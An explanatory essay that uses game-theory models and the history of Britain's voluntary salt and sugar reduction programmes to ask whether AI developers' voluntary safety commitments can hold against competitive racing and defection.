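# Can voluntary AI safety commitments hold? Evidence from salt and sugar reduction

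## Why companies struggle to sell a safer product alone

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company to meet a standard that the law doesn't require. It is a collective commitment when several competitors make the same promise together. Food makers have made voluntary commitments about salt and sugar since the early 2000s. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, have made them about testing and security, most visibly at the White House in 2023. In both industries, a company that acts alone may lose customers. A soup maker that cuts salt may lose buyers to a rival whose soup is saltier, and an AI developer that delays a release or trains its model to refuse more requests may lose users to a rival that releases sooner or has a more permissive model.

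The Campbell Soup Company ran into this problem in the United States. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Campbell’s to add salt back into Select Harvest soups* (2011), the company cut the sodium in its 31 Select Harvest soups from about 700–800 milligrams a serving to about 480. In July 2011 Denise Morrison, the incoming chief executive, told investors that the company would raise sodium back to 650 milligrams to improve the taste, and the share price rose 1.3 percent. Campbell's soup sales were weak at the time, but that could have had many causes, and the newspaper reported no comparison with similar soups that had kept their salt. The case is therefore better evidence of what managers and investors believed about salt than of how buyers responded to the change.

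Their belief was common in the trade. Watson's *The uncomfortable truth about Campbell's salt u-turn* (2011) described manufacturers who reformulated products (changed the recipes, here to lower salt or sugar) "by stealth", because telling customers did not raise sales and might lower them. The work was expensive, and hardest to justify on cheap products that sell in large volumes. Critics also focused on big brands, while many smaller makers went on selling very salty food unnoticed. Morrison still called the salt cuts "absolutely the right thing for our company to do", and the Campbell Soup Company's *Campbell Continues to Provide Consumers with an Array of Lower Sodium Choices* (2011) listed 90 lower-sodium soups that would stay on sale. A company can evidently sell a safer product to people who look for one, but it is harder to change the product that everybody else buys.

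Soup buyers can at least read the sodium content on the label, but Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that buyers of AI systems usually cannot judge how safe those systems are, so they cannot pay more for the safer one. An AI developer that delays may also lose more than this year's sales, because the first company to market can lock in users and get early access to scarce hardware, data and researchers. They concede that entering a market second is sometimes better, and that their argument is weaker if this is true of AI. Whether users leave a more cautious model is an empirical question.

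### Two soup makers

This example illustrates the incentives with invented numbers. Two firms share a market, and each chooses whether to sell its ordinary soup or a lower-salt one. The table gives Firm A's profit, with Firm B's in brackets.

| | B sells ordinary soup | B sells lower-salt soup |
|---|---|---|
| A sells ordinary soup | 10 (10) | 12 (7) |
| A sells lower-salt soup | 7 (12) | 9.5 (9.5) |

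If B keeps its ordinary soup, A earns 10 by doing the same and 7 by cutting salt. If B cuts salt, A earns 12 by keeping its ordinary soup and 9.5 by cutting salt too. A therefore earns more with ordinary soup whatever B does, and the same is true for B.

The two firms earn 10 each when neither cuts salt and 9.5 each when both do, because the new recipe costs more and a few buyers give up soup. They would therefore have no reason to sign a contract to cut salt together, even a perfectly enforceable one. This means they are not yet in a prisoner's dilemma, the textbook game in which two players would both gain from cooperating but each does better by cheating. When neither firm cuts salt, the people who lose are those whose blood pressure rises, and their loss appears in neither firm's accounts. For a pledge to exist, something outside the market has to make inaction less attractive to the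 firms.

### The threat of a law

That something is often a backstop, meaning a law, a tax or a credible threat of one that applies if the voluntary commitment fails. Suppose the government is considering a salt law that would cost each firm 2 and would pass with probability p if the firms did nothing. Doing nothing is now worth 10 − 2p to each firm. A joint pledge is worth 9.5, so they prefer the pledge once p exceeds 0.25.

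The economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli published a model of this bargain in 1998, with a polluter in place of the soup makers. The firm accepts a voluntary standard when meeting it costs less than the cost of a law multiplied by the probability, p, that the law passes. In the soup market the pledge costs 0.5 and the law costs 2, so the soup makers accept the pledge when p is above 0.25. A likelier law can also secure a stricter pledge. At p = 0.5 the soup makers would accept any joint standard that cost them less than 1 each, twice the cost of the current pledge. Segerson and Miceli (1997) likewise report in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* that a higher probability of legislation generally increases the amount of pollution that the firm agrees to cut.

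The result depends on assumptions that a real industry may not meet. *Nonpoint pollution control* (Segerson and Wu, 2006) describes the 1998 model as a negotiation between a regulator and either one firm or one representative of the whole industry, so no firm can act separately from the rest. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) points out that in a 1999 version, the probability of legislation is fixed, whatever the firm does. It adds that economists in this field usually assume perfect enforcement, so that a firm that signs also complies.

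But firms do influence legislation. If p stands at 0.4, the soup makers expect 9.2 from doing nothing and prefer the pledge. If lobbying can cut p to 0.2, doing nothing is worth 9.6, and they will lobby as long as it costs each of them less than 0.1. Glachant adds lobbying to the model and drops the assumption that firms keep their word. The regulator's only punishment for a broken agreement is then the law itself, which arrives later, so a firm that gives little weight to later years may sign just to delay the law, with no intention of complying.

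The regulator's threat must also last, because companies can easily put salt back. Segerson and Wu note that if the regulator drops the threat once firms have met the target, firms that can reverse their changes have no reason to keep them.

### Defection, sanctions and levies

Suppose p is high enough and both firms have signed. Each earns 9.5 by complying, but could earn 12 by keeping the old recipe while the other changes. This would be defection, which means breaking, weakening or never carrying out a commitment while rivals keep theirs. The threatened law makes both firms better off with the pledge than without it, but each still gains by defecting, so the game has become a true prisoner's dilemma. Even if one firm's defection were certain to trigger the law for both, the defector would earn 12 − 2 = 10, which is still more than 9.5.

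A heavier threat can lead one firm to do all the work while its rival does nothing. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, take two identical polluters who must together cut emissions from 20 units to 16 or pay a tax of $4 a unit. If both cut, each earns $96. If neither does, the tax leaves each with $64. If only one cuts, it earns $84 and its rival earns $100. Since $84 is better than $64, one firm makes the whole cut, and the industry meets its target even though the other firm free-rides. A soup maker that reformulates alone drops from 10 to 7, so it would do this only if the expected cost of the law exceeded 3 and the government were satisfied with one firm's effort.

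Otherwise the pledge needs a sanction. Let F be what a defector loses if caught, through a fine, expulsion from the scheme or damage to its reputation, and let q be the probability of being caught, which depends on monitoring. A firm that expects its rival to comply will comply too when qF exceeds 2.5. If monitors catch half of all defectors, F must be more than 5, which is over half of what an honest firm earns. If they catch nine in ten, an F of 2.8 is enough.

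Those figures assume that each firm trusts its rival to comply. Leaving the threatened law aside, a firm that expects its rival to cheat would earn 7 by complying and 10 − qF by cheating, so it complies only when qF exceeds 3. When qF is between 2.5 and 3, the pledge therefore holds only while the firms trust each other. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) also relies on sanctions. It models companies racing to dominate a market with AI, which choose freely whether to enter a binding agreement and are punished by their peers or an institution if they sign and then break it. But a company that never signs can't be punished for breaking the agreement, so in the soup market it would earn the same 12 as a cheat, at no risk.

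A levy, a tax on the less safe version of a product, applies to signers and non-signers alike. If its rival has reformulated, a firm selling ordinary soup earns 12 minus the levy, which is less than the 9.5 it would earn from lower-salt soup once the levy exceeds 2.5. If the rival has not reformulated, the firm earns 10 minus the levy, which is less than 7 once the levy exceeds 3. With a levy above 3, lower-salt soup is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both firms switch, each earns 9.5 and neither pays the levy. Nutrition Insight's *UK sodium reduction scheme “not fit for purpose”* reports that the campaign group Action on Salt points to Britain's levy on sugary soft drinks as a success of this kind. A mandatory limit, a legal maximum for every seller, takes the saltier soup off the market.

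The same numbers help explain why some companies ask for regulation. In The Food Foundation's *Lobbying for Good*, a nutrition manager at the frozen-food maker Nomad Foods calls for rules that would level the playing field. Two firms that both sell salty soup would rather have no law, but a firm that has cut its salt alone would earn 9.5 instead of 7 if a limit forced its rival to follow.

### The same concern about AI

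*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) applied this reasoning to AI well before today's companies made their pledges. It models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team picks a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety level. The highest score wins, and the winner's AI causes a disaster with a probability of one minus its safety level. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams, e measures how much a team minds another winning, and μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If μ and e are both 1, each of two teams chooses 0.5, while each of five teams chooses 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent.

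Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, describe a company as cooperating if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and as defecting if it does not. Whether cooperation is rational depends on the four payoffs in a table like the one above and on trust, the probability that the company assigns to others cooperating. By this test, a soup maker does better by defecting whatever it expects its rival to do. It gains 3 by selling ordinary soup if it is sure the rival will defect, and 2.5 if it is sure the rival will cooperate. Trust alone therefore cannot make cooperation rational, and the payoffs also have to change.

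AI developers may start from a better position, because a serious accident could ruin them along with everyone else. Suppose that carelessness by both firms exposed each to an expected loss of 1. Doing nothing would then be worth 9 to each firm, less than the 9.5 from mutual care, so both would want a pledge even without government involvement. Askell and colleagues treat AI as a possible case of this kind. So does Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, which calls it "a classic prisoner's dilemma". A firm would still gain by defecting unless it stood to lose more than 2.5 from its own recklessness. Wildeford observes that a company can leave a voluntary commitment at any time with little immediate penalty, which in the soup market would mean an F close to zero.

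Researchers disagree about how much restraint a shared danger can produce. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. In their main analysis, both firms race if the risk of disaster is low. If the risk is high, mutual restraint is stable and racing is not, and at intermediate levels either can happen. Restraint can hold without a government because each firm can see the other speed up and can respond. It is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival reacts.

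Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful. In Gan's model, each developer chooses once what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable, so it cannot later reward or punish a rival, and it bears only part of the danger its speed creates. When three developers race, the most dangerous period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under a common rule, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 percent. If only one developer adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down somewhat and the industry gets only part of the benefit. The 75 percent figure is an input from a published scenario, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range, so the comparison between acting alone and acting together deserves more weight than the percentages.

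Some behavioural evidence fits the models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants in an experiment are very different from company boards, but the result is a reason to watch an industry's laggards as closely as its leaders.

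### Four questions to ask of a pledge

Who monitors the commitment largely determines q, and it also matters whether the monitor can act on what it finds. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes of industry self-regulation, Responsible Care in the chemical industry and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Observers generally rate the nuclear scheme as more successful, and Askell and colleagues suggest that this may be because a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can monitor it and impose meaningful sanctions.

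An open breach by a famous brand is easy to see. Small firms that never joined a commitment and signers that later loosen their promise draw less attention, but they can put the same pressure on the companies that comply.

The backstop's strength depends on the size of the penalty, how likely a government is to impose it, and whether the threat remains after the first success.

Nobody can tell what people eat from a list of signatures, so researchers who study salt and sugar often use a sales-weighted average, which counts each product in proportion to how much of it people buy. If a soup with 700 milligrams of sodium has nine-tenths of the market and one with 400 milligrams has the rest, the simple average is 550 and the sales-weighted average is 670. Researchers also need a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the policy. Campbell's 650-milligram soup was 35 percent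 saltier than the version it replaced and up to 19 percent less salty than the original, so whether it counts as a reduction depends on which soup it is compared with. AI safety has no agreed unit like the milligram. Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. An outsider can often check only that the document exists and that the developer ran the tests it describes.

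## Britain's salt targets before and after 2011

Britain has run its voluntary salt programme in two ways. From 2003 to 2010 the Food Standards Agency (FSA), a public body that works at arm's length from ministers, set salt targets for each type of food and checked whether companies met them. In 2011 the Department of Health moved the programme into the Public Health Responsibility Deal, a partnership in which companies chose which pledges to sign and reported on their own progress. The national goal stayed at 6 grams of salt a day, and many of the same companies took part. The change therefore offers a rough test of what outside monitoring and the threat of a law add to a voluntary commitment.

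### Targets for 85 kinds of food

A committee of government advisers recommended the 6-gram limit in 1994. MacGregor, He and Pombo-Rodrigues (2015) say in *Food and the responsibility deal* that the Department of Health rejected the advice in 1996, and that experts on salt and blood pressure responded by setting up Consensus Action on Salt and Health (CASH), the campaign group now called Action on Salt. MacGregor chaired the group, its members included He, and Pombo-Rodrigues worked for it, so they are describing events their own side took part in.

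In 2003 a second advisory committee found strong evidence that salt raises blood pressure, and the FSA adopted salt reduction as a policy. It made the targets voluntary but did not leave the monitoring to the companies. In 2005 it drew up targets for 85 categories of food, generally cuts of 10 to 20 percent, and in 2006 it published them for companies to meet by 2010. After two years the FSA would review progress with the industry and set another cut of the same size, due two years after the first. It planned to repeat this until average intake reached 6 grams, and in 2009 it published the second round of targets, for 2012.

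Some targets limited the sales-weighted average salt content of a category, and others set a maximum for every product. Magnusson and Reeve (2015) explain in *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”* that a scheme needs both, because if only the average counts, a company can leave a very salty product unchanged and offset it by launching a low-salt one.

The FSA tracked the salt in processed foods through a databank and used urine surveys to measure the population's intake. Frequent product surveys named the saltiest products, bringing publicity that companies disliked. Ministers also repeatedly threatened to make the targets compulsory if companies ignored them, the kind of threat Segerson and Miceli's model requires. The government ran a public awareness campaign from 2004 to 2009. The share of adults who said they were trying to eat less salt rose from 34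 to 43 percent.

The average salt content of bread, the largest source of salt in the British diet, fell by about 20 percent between 2001 and 2011. *Surveys of the salt content in UK bread*, by Brinsden, He and colleagues, reports an average of 1.23 grams of salt per 100 grams in 2001, 1.05 in 2006 and 0.98 in 2011. The surveys covered only 40 products in 2001 and 203 in 2011, but salt in the 18 products that appeared in all three surveys fell by a similar 17 percent. The share of products that met the 2012 targets rose from 28 to 71 percent.

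Almost three-quarters of the fall in bread's salt content came by the end of 2006, the year the FSA published its first targets. Bakers may have moved early because they knew the targets were coming, or because CASH had been campaigning since 1996. There was no group of similar bakers outside the programme, so nobody can tell how much salt bakers would have removed without it.

Supermarkets moved faster than the big brands. Queen Mary University of London's *New research reveals significant reductions of salt levels in UK bread* reports that just under 90 percent of supermarkets' own bread already met the 2012 targets in 2011, compared with under 50 percent of branded bread. The Federation of Bakers, a trade body, replied in Fab Flour's *Salt reductions in UK bread meet 2012 targets* that all its members' branded bread had since met the targets and contained 27 percent less salt than in 2004.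 If the federation is right, the slower firms caught up around the deadline. The government then tightened the target for bread to 0.90 grams by 2017 and 0.85 grams by 2024.

### Why a gradual cut can go unnoticed

People who eat salty food come to prefer it, and bread with much less salt tastes bland to them at first. If the salt is reduced gradually, their taste can adjust.

Researchers at a Sydney hospital tested this in a randomised trial published in 2003. They gave 110 staff bread for six weeks. One group's bread had the usual amount of salt, while the salt in the other group's bread fell by 5 percent each week, until about a quarter of it had gone. The volunteers did not know which bread they had. Those on the reduced bread rated it as less salty on a scale, but they were no more likely than the others to report a change from week to week, and they liked it just as much.

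Giving people free bread at work for six weeks is an easier test of salt reduction than selling it in a supermarket alongside many alternatives. Still, the review *Effect of Salt Reduction on Consumer Acceptance and Sensory Quality of Food* describes a similar four-week experiment with a breakfast buffet, in which gradually cutting the bread's salt by 50 percent did not reduce how much of it people ate. Salt is harder to cut in some foods than in others. *Is a Consumer Perception of Salt Modification a Sensory or a Behavioural Phenomenon?* reports that tasters liked white bread as much with less salt, but liked a multigrain bread less when it contained 15 percent less salt. It also reports that bakers see any salt cut as a serious risk to sales.

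A common timetable reduces that risk. Suppose all bakers remove 5 percent of the salt each year. A baker who is a year ahead sells bread with only about 5 percent less salt than the others' bread, and customers get used to less salt whichever loaf they buy. A baker who makes the same cuts alone for five years ends up selling bread with nearly a quarter less salt than rival loaves, and customers who also eat those loaves have little chance to adapt. The timetable gives participating bakers less protection against a baker who never joins, whose bread eventually becomes noticeably saltier than theirs.

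MacGregor and colleagues say that the food industry reported no loss of sales from Britain's salt cuts. They cite a case study of one Scottish baker, which is weak evidence for a claim about a whole industry.

### Measuring salt in urine

Most people don't know how much salt they eat, so the official surveys measure sodium in urine, where about 93 percent of the sodium in food ends up. *National Diet and Nutrition Survey* (Ashford, Jones and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. A participant collects all their urine for 24 hours and takes three tablets of para-aminobenzoic acid (PABA), which the body excretes in urine. The laboratory accepts the collection as complete if it recovers between 70 and 103 percent of the PABA. It then multiplies the concentration of sodium by the volume of urine and converts the result to salt, at 17.1 millimoles of sodium per gram. The average in 2018/19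 was 143 millimoles, or 8.4 grams of salt. This slightly understates what people eat because it assumes that all the sodium reaches the urine, but every survey makes the same assumption.

The method is accurate but demanding. For 2018/19 the researchers started with a list of 3,575 people and ended with 596 usable collections. They designed the survey to detect a fall of about half a gram since 2014, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

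The usual account of the FSA years is that average salt intake fell 15 percent, from 9.5 grams a day in 2003 to 8.1 in 2011. The 2003 figure assumes that intake did not change between 2001 and 2005. The 2011 figure comes from before officials recalculated the results to account for changes in laboratory methods. Public Health England's *New PHE data on salt consumption levels* (2016) gives the 2011 average as 8.5 grams. The table shows the corrected averages and the geometric means, which Ashford and colleagues use for trends because a few people with very high intakes affect them less.

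| Survey | Average (grams a day) | Geometric mean (grams a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005/06 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| 2008/09 | – | 7.5 |
| 2011 | 8.5 | 7.7 |
| 2014 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| 2018/19 | 8.4 | 7.5 |

The geometric mean for 2011 includes some people surveyed in 2012, and the table leaves out three years with samples of only 109 to 155 people. Salt intake fell during the FSA's programme, but by less than the 15 percent that campaigners often cite, and it stayed well above 6 grams.

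### The Responsibility Deal

After the 2010 election Andrew Lansley, the new health secretary, moved responsibility for nutrition from the FSA to his own department. According to MacGregor and colleagues, he wanted to scrap the 2012 salt targets. He kept them after CASH lobbied him, but refused to set new ones for 2014. The next targets, for 2017, were not published until 2014, and many were weaker than the department and CASH had first suggested.

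Under the Deal, companies chose which pledges to sign, wrote plans for carrying them out and reported once a year. Some pledges required figures, but for others a written description was enough. The department published the reports and continued the urine surveys, but it relied on companies to report on their own products, in a form that MacGregor and colleagues found harder to analyse than the data the FSA had collected. They say that some companies missed the 2012 targets and that the department did little about it.

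Many companies also stayed out, and they faced no penalty for refusing. Magnusson and Reeve found that only 78 of the Deal's 776 partners in June 2015 had signed the pledge to meet the 2012 salt targets. The salt pledges for caterers had between 9 and 15 signatories each. About 60 percent of manufacturers and retailers signed up to the 2017 targets in the first year, but Unilever, Kellogg's and McDonald's did not.

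Because companies could refuse to join, they also had a say in what the pledges contained. According to Magnusson and Reeve, the researchers Panjwani and Caraher argue that companies weakened the Deal's calorie pledge in return for joining. The final version had no numerical measures, and companies promised to report on "actions" where an earlier draft had said "progress".

Most of the health organisations that had joined the Deal soon left. One of their complaints was that the government had not committed to any other action if the pledges failed. It had said it would consider legislation, but gave no date and no level of failure that would trigger a law.

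### A slower fall after 2011?

In July 2019 a team of epidemiologists published the first estimate of how the change had affected salt intake. They applied interrupted time series analysis to urine samples from surveys in 2000/01, 2006, 2008, 2011 and 2014. This method fits a trend to the years before a policy and checks whether the trend changes when the policy starts. If nothing else important happened at the same time, the policy is a plausible cause of any change.

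Before 2011, men's salt intake fell by 0.20 grams a day each year (95 percent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.29), and women's by 0.12 grams (0.06 to 0.18). From 2011, men's intake fell by 0.11 grams a day each year (0.06 to 0.15), and women's by 0.07 grams (0.04 to 0.11). By this estimate, salt intake kept falling under the Deal, but at little more than half the earlier rate.

The team then used a computer model of the English population aged 30 to 84 to estimate the effect on health. They compared the slower trend with one in which intake kept falling as it had before 2011. In the model, salt raises blood pressure, which leads to heart disease and stroke after a delay of about five years. The team estimated that the slower fall caused roughly 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease between 2011 and 2018, with an interquartile range of 6,700 to 13,000, and 1,500 extra cases of stomach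 cancer (510 to 2,300). They put the cost at about £160 million in healthcare and lost work. If the slower trend continued, they expected another 26,000 cardiovascular cases (20,000 to 31,000) between 2019 and 2025.

The estimate for deaths is much weaker. The model gave 710 extra cardiovascular deaths by 2018, with an interquartile range of −510 to 2,300, so it is compatible with no extra deaths. That range covers only the middle half of the simulated results, and a conventional 95 percent range would be wider. MacGregor and colleagues had earlier estimated that about 6,000 deaths could have been prevented over four "lost" years. For that estimate, they assumed that intake had stopped falling completely and used the uncorrected survey results.

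These numbers depend heavily on the counterfactual. If the earlier decline had continued in a straight line, average intake would have reached 6.5 grams in 2020 and 5.8 grams in 2025, below the national goal. When the team assumed that progress would have slowed anyway, with intake at 6.6 grams in 2025, they estimated fewer extra cardiovascular cases, with 6,100 by 2018 and 14,000 for 2019 to 2025.

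Experts differed over how much weight to give this study. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at salt intake* collected five responses. Alun Hughes, a physiologist at University College London with no declared interests, called the work good quality. He thought the assumption of a continued decline was "not implausible" but impossible to verify. Francesco Cappuccio of the University of Warwick said the data could not prove causation and response rates were low, but the result was consistent with other evidence. Tracy Parker, a dietitian at the British Heart Foundation, pointed out that the study did not show why the decline had slowed.

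Tom Sanders, a retired professor of nutrition at King's College London, was the most sceptical. He called the health benefits "extraordinarily high" for such a small difference in salt, and doubted that salt was a major cause of stomach cancer. He thought salt reduction had stalled partly because many people dislike unsalted food. Sanders declared past consultancy work and fees from food companies. MacGregor, who called the Deal "a tragedy for public health", was not neutral either, as he had campaigned against it for years.

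### What else could explain the slowdown

The timing is the biggest problem for the claim that the Deal was responsible. Ashford and colleagues looked for changes between consecutive surveys and found only one significant fall, between 2005/06 and 2008/09. From 2008/09 to 2018/19 the average change was 0.0 percent a year (−0.6 to 0.7). On this reading, progress stopped while the FSA was still in charge. The 2019 study could not have found this, because it assumed a steady trend up to 2010 and allowed it to change only when the Deal began.

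The study also had little data from after the change. Only two of its main surveys, those of 2011 and 2014, fell within the Deal, and the first took place in the year the Deal began. So few noisy surveys can't settle whether the Deal sped up or slowed the decline in salt intake. In Public Health England's corrected averages, intake fell by 0.3 grams between 2005/06 and 2011 and by 0.5 grams in the next three years. The faster fall shouldn't be credited to the Deal, because differences of that size can arise by chance and the average was back up to 8.4 grams in 2018/19. The study repeated its analysis with extra data from smaller annual surveys and got similar results, but those surveys had as few as six people in some age groups.

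Companies may also have made the easy cuts first. Public Health England's *Development of 2024 salt reduction targets* (2020) records that food companies, when consulted on those later targets, said their earlier reductions had left limited scope for more. Some limits are real, because salt helps dough to form and keeps botulism bacteria from growing in meat. But Brinsden and colleagues found that similar loaves still varied widely in salt content in 2011, which suggests that the saltier brands could have cut their salt to competitors' levels.

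Later data on products give this explanation mixed support. *Changes in the salt content of packaged foods sold in supermarkets* finds that the salt content of bread changed little between 2015 and 2020. Bread still contained 0.93 grams of salt per 100 grams in 2020 and had missed its 2017 target. But the paper describes the rate of change for packaged food in general as in line with that between 2006 and 2011, when the sodium in 47,000 products fell by 7 percent. If packaged food as a whole kept improving at that rate, companies had not run out of cuts to make, and restaurants, takeaways and home cooking may partly explain the flat trend in salt intake.

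Another possible explanation is the end of the public awareness campaign in 2009, close to when the official trend flattened. People who had been trying to use less salt at home may have stopped, which would raise intake without any change in what companies sold.

The evidence therefore shows that salt intake stopped falling at some point between 2008 and 2014 and that the Deal failed to produce a lasting new decline, which is a narrower claim than campaigners make. It is not known whether the FSA's programme would have done better after 2011. The case against the Deal rests at least as much on its design as on the urine surveys. The Deal left a gap in the targets, let companies report on themselves and had no consequences for those that stayed out.

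### Adding control in steps

Magnusson and Reeve, legal scholars at the University of Sydney, want to repair the Deal without going straight to a salt law. They draw on the theory of responsive regulation, in which a government starts with cooperation and becomes stricter only if companies do not respond. The prospect of each stricter step is meant to encourage companies to act sooner to avoid it.

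In the first phase the targets would stay voluntary. Companies would report which products they had changed. The department would publicly criticise companies that fell behind and recruit the companies that contribute the most salt to the food supply. It would also publicly threaten legal maximums for some high-volume products if companies failed to meet 80 percent of the targets within three years.

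If that did not work, large manufacturers and retailers would have to join the scheme, and an independent body such as the FSA would run it. Products above a salt limit would have to carry a warning label, and the government might tax high-salt foods in categories with too little progress. In a third phase, companies that were doing well would stay under the voluntary scheme, while those that kept missing targets would have to sign enforceable plans, with fines for breaking them. The fourth and last phase would set mandatory limits for a wide range of foods.

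In simpler schemes, heavy penalties for signatories discourage companies from signing. The proposal addresses this by applying its later phases to companies that don't sign as well. It also gives the monitor's findings a consequence, since a missed target would trigger the next step.

The proposal's weakness is that it depends on the government to carry out its threats. Lansley's reforms had just shown that a new minister could reverse a scheme's direction, and nothing in the proposal would stop the next one from doing the same. In 2018 Public Health England published its first detailed assessment based on commercial sales data, after years in which, as Just Food noted, the industry had reported on its own progress. Retailers and manufacturers had met just over half of the 2017 targets for average salt content, although 81 percent of their products were below the maximums. On the averages,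 the industry would have failed Magnusson and Reeve's 80 percent test, but the government did not respond with legal limits.

### From the 2017 targets to 2026

The assessment was still better than some observers had predicted. Caraher and Perry (2017), in *Sugar, salt, and the limits of self regulation in the food industry*, cited a CASH survey in which only one of 28 food categories was on track, and concluded that voluntary agreements were not working for salt or for the newer sugar programme.

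The government persisted with voluntary targets, publishing new ones for 2024 in September 2020. It also published a progress report, in which the British Nutrition Foundation saw little progress between 2017 and 2018, according to FoodNavigator's *New salt reduction targets for UK as progress report reveals ‘little’ improvement* (2020). In *Salt reduction targets for 2024*, Public Health England promised "transparent monitoring" and expected a report on the industry's progress in 2022. Action on Salt complained in *Benefits of Salt Reduction* (2023) that this report had still not appeared.

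Claims about more recent progress are hard to compare. In January 2026 the health minister Baroness Merron told the House of Lords, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Food* (2026), that the voluntary programme had cut salt by up to 20 percent in some products, and that restaurants and takeaways were further behind than shops and manufacturers. The 20 percent figure describes the best results, so it is little guide to the typical product. FoodBev Media's *UK food manufacturers cut salt, sugar and calories by nearly a fifth* reports a different measure from the Food and Drink Federation, the manufacturers' trade body. By that measure, the salt that branded products contribute to the grocery market fell by almost a fifth in five years. That total could also have fallen because shoppers switched from brands to supermarkets' own products, so it does not show how far companies changed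 their recipes.

The 8.4 grams measured in 2018/19 was still in use in January 2026, when Sustain's *Brits eat the equivalent of 22 packets of crisps a day* (2026) quoted it. Estimates of what the 2024 targets could achieve therefore come from models. The University of Oxford's *Researchers find reducing salt in everyday foods could prevent tens of thousands* (2026) describes one that estimates how many heart attacks and strokes Britain would have avoided if the industry had fully met the targets.

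The government has now proposed a partly compulsory system, though it covers the overall healthiness of food rather than salt specifically. Its 10-Year Health Plan of 2025 promised that large food businesses would have to report how healthy their sales are and then face targets for improving them. BakeryandSnacks' *Why salt reduction is getting harder for food makers* (2026) explains that companies could choose how to respond, for instance by changing recipes, prices or promotions. A company might therefore meet its target without reducing the salt in its bread.

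The FSA may return as the enforcer. A minister had named it as a potential regulator of the new system, according to a paper to the agency's board, *Healthier Food Targets and Reporting (HFTR)* (Chaudhary, Cooper and Holmes, 2026). But the first step, a public consultation, was late. On 12 November 2026, 68 health organisations and experts wrote to the health secretary, asking for the consultation and warning that there might not be enough time to introduce the policy before the next election (Obesity Health Alliance, *Health Experts Warn Government is Running Out of Time*, 2026).

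## Britain's voluntary sugar programme

In August 2016 the British government challenged the food industry to cut sugar by 20 percent by 2020 in the foods that contribute most sugar to children's diets. Public Health England ran the programme and modelled it on the salt targets. The agency set a target for each type of food and measured progress itself, whereas the Responsibility Deal had left companies to report on their own products. By 2020 the sales-weighted average sugar content of these foods had fallen by 3.5 percent.

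### Three ways to cut sugar

The programme covered biscuits, breakfast cereals, cakes, chocolate, sweets, ice cream, puddings, yoghurts, sweet spreads, and "morning goods" such as pastries and buns. In surveys from 2012 to 2014, these foods supplied about a third of the sugar children consumed. The government left out sugary soft drinks because it was preparing a levy on them.

*Sugar Reduction* (Tedstone, Targett and colleagues, 2017) set out the programme's guidelines. Companies could change their recipes, make portions smaller or persuade customers to buy products with less sugar. Each category's average sugar content was to fall 5 percent below its 2015 level by August 2017 and 20 percent below it by 2020. Because the average was sales-weighted, a company could not make much progress just by launching a low-sugar version that few people bought. Tedstone and colleagues noted that such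 versions usually have a small market share and urged companies to concentrate on their best-sellers.

However, smaller portions do not change the programme's main measure, sugar per 100 grams. If a chocolate maker shrank a 50-gram bar containing 25 grams of sugar to 40 grams, the bar would contain 20 grams of sugar, but still 50 grams per 100. The guidelines recommended smaller portions as the most relevant route for chocolate and sweets, but still asked for 20 percent less sugar per 100 grams.

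Public Health England also tracked calories per serving, which would have reflected that change. According to the final official assessment, *Sugar reduction* (2022), calories per serving fell 3.2 percent for chocolate and rose 4.4 percent for sweets between 2015 and 2020. Companies evidently made little use of this option either.

The sales figures came from Kantar, a market research company that has a panel of 30,000 households record the food they bring home. Kantar's terms required officials to get each company's permission before publishing its results. For the final assessment, officials asked 106 companies, of which 58 agreed, 5 refused and 43 did not reply. The Food Standards Agency had publicly named the saltiest products, but under the sugar programme a company could keep its results private by not replying.

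The programme had no penalty for missing a target. Ministers would use the progress reports to decide whether to consider "alternative levers", which the guidelines did not specify. Just Food reported at the time that campaigners objected to the lack of an enforcement plan. Public Health England had also proposed sugar guidelines for new products, but dropped them after almost all the businesses that responded called them unhelpful. The industry was "willing to take on the challenge", according to Food Manufacture's *Manufacturers set target to cut sugar 20% by 2020* (2017).

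### Results by category

The first target was due only five months after the guidelines came out, and companies missed it. *Sugar reduction* (Niblett, Coyle and colleagues, 2019) reports a first-year fall of 2 percent, against a target of 5 percent. The fall since 2015 reached 2.9 percent in 2018, 3.0 percent in 2019 and 3.5 percent in 2020. The table shows the final results for food sold in shops.

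| Food | Sugar in 2015 (g per 100 g) | Sugar in 2020 (g per 100 g) | Change | Change in total sugar sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast cereals | 16.7 | 14.2 | −14.9% | −11.3% |
| Yoghurts | 12.5 | 10.8 | −13.5% | −18.4% |
| Sweet spreads and sauces | 32.1 | 28.9 | −10.1% | +24.5% |
| Ice cream and lollies | 20.5 | 19.0 | −7.2% | +10.2% |
| Morning goods | 12.4 | 11.8 | −4.9% | – |
| Cakes | 34.1 | 33.0 | −3.2% | – |
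| Biscuits | 31.6 | 30.6 | −3.1% | +9.5% |
| Sweets | 61.3 | 59.5 | −2.8% | +9.6% |
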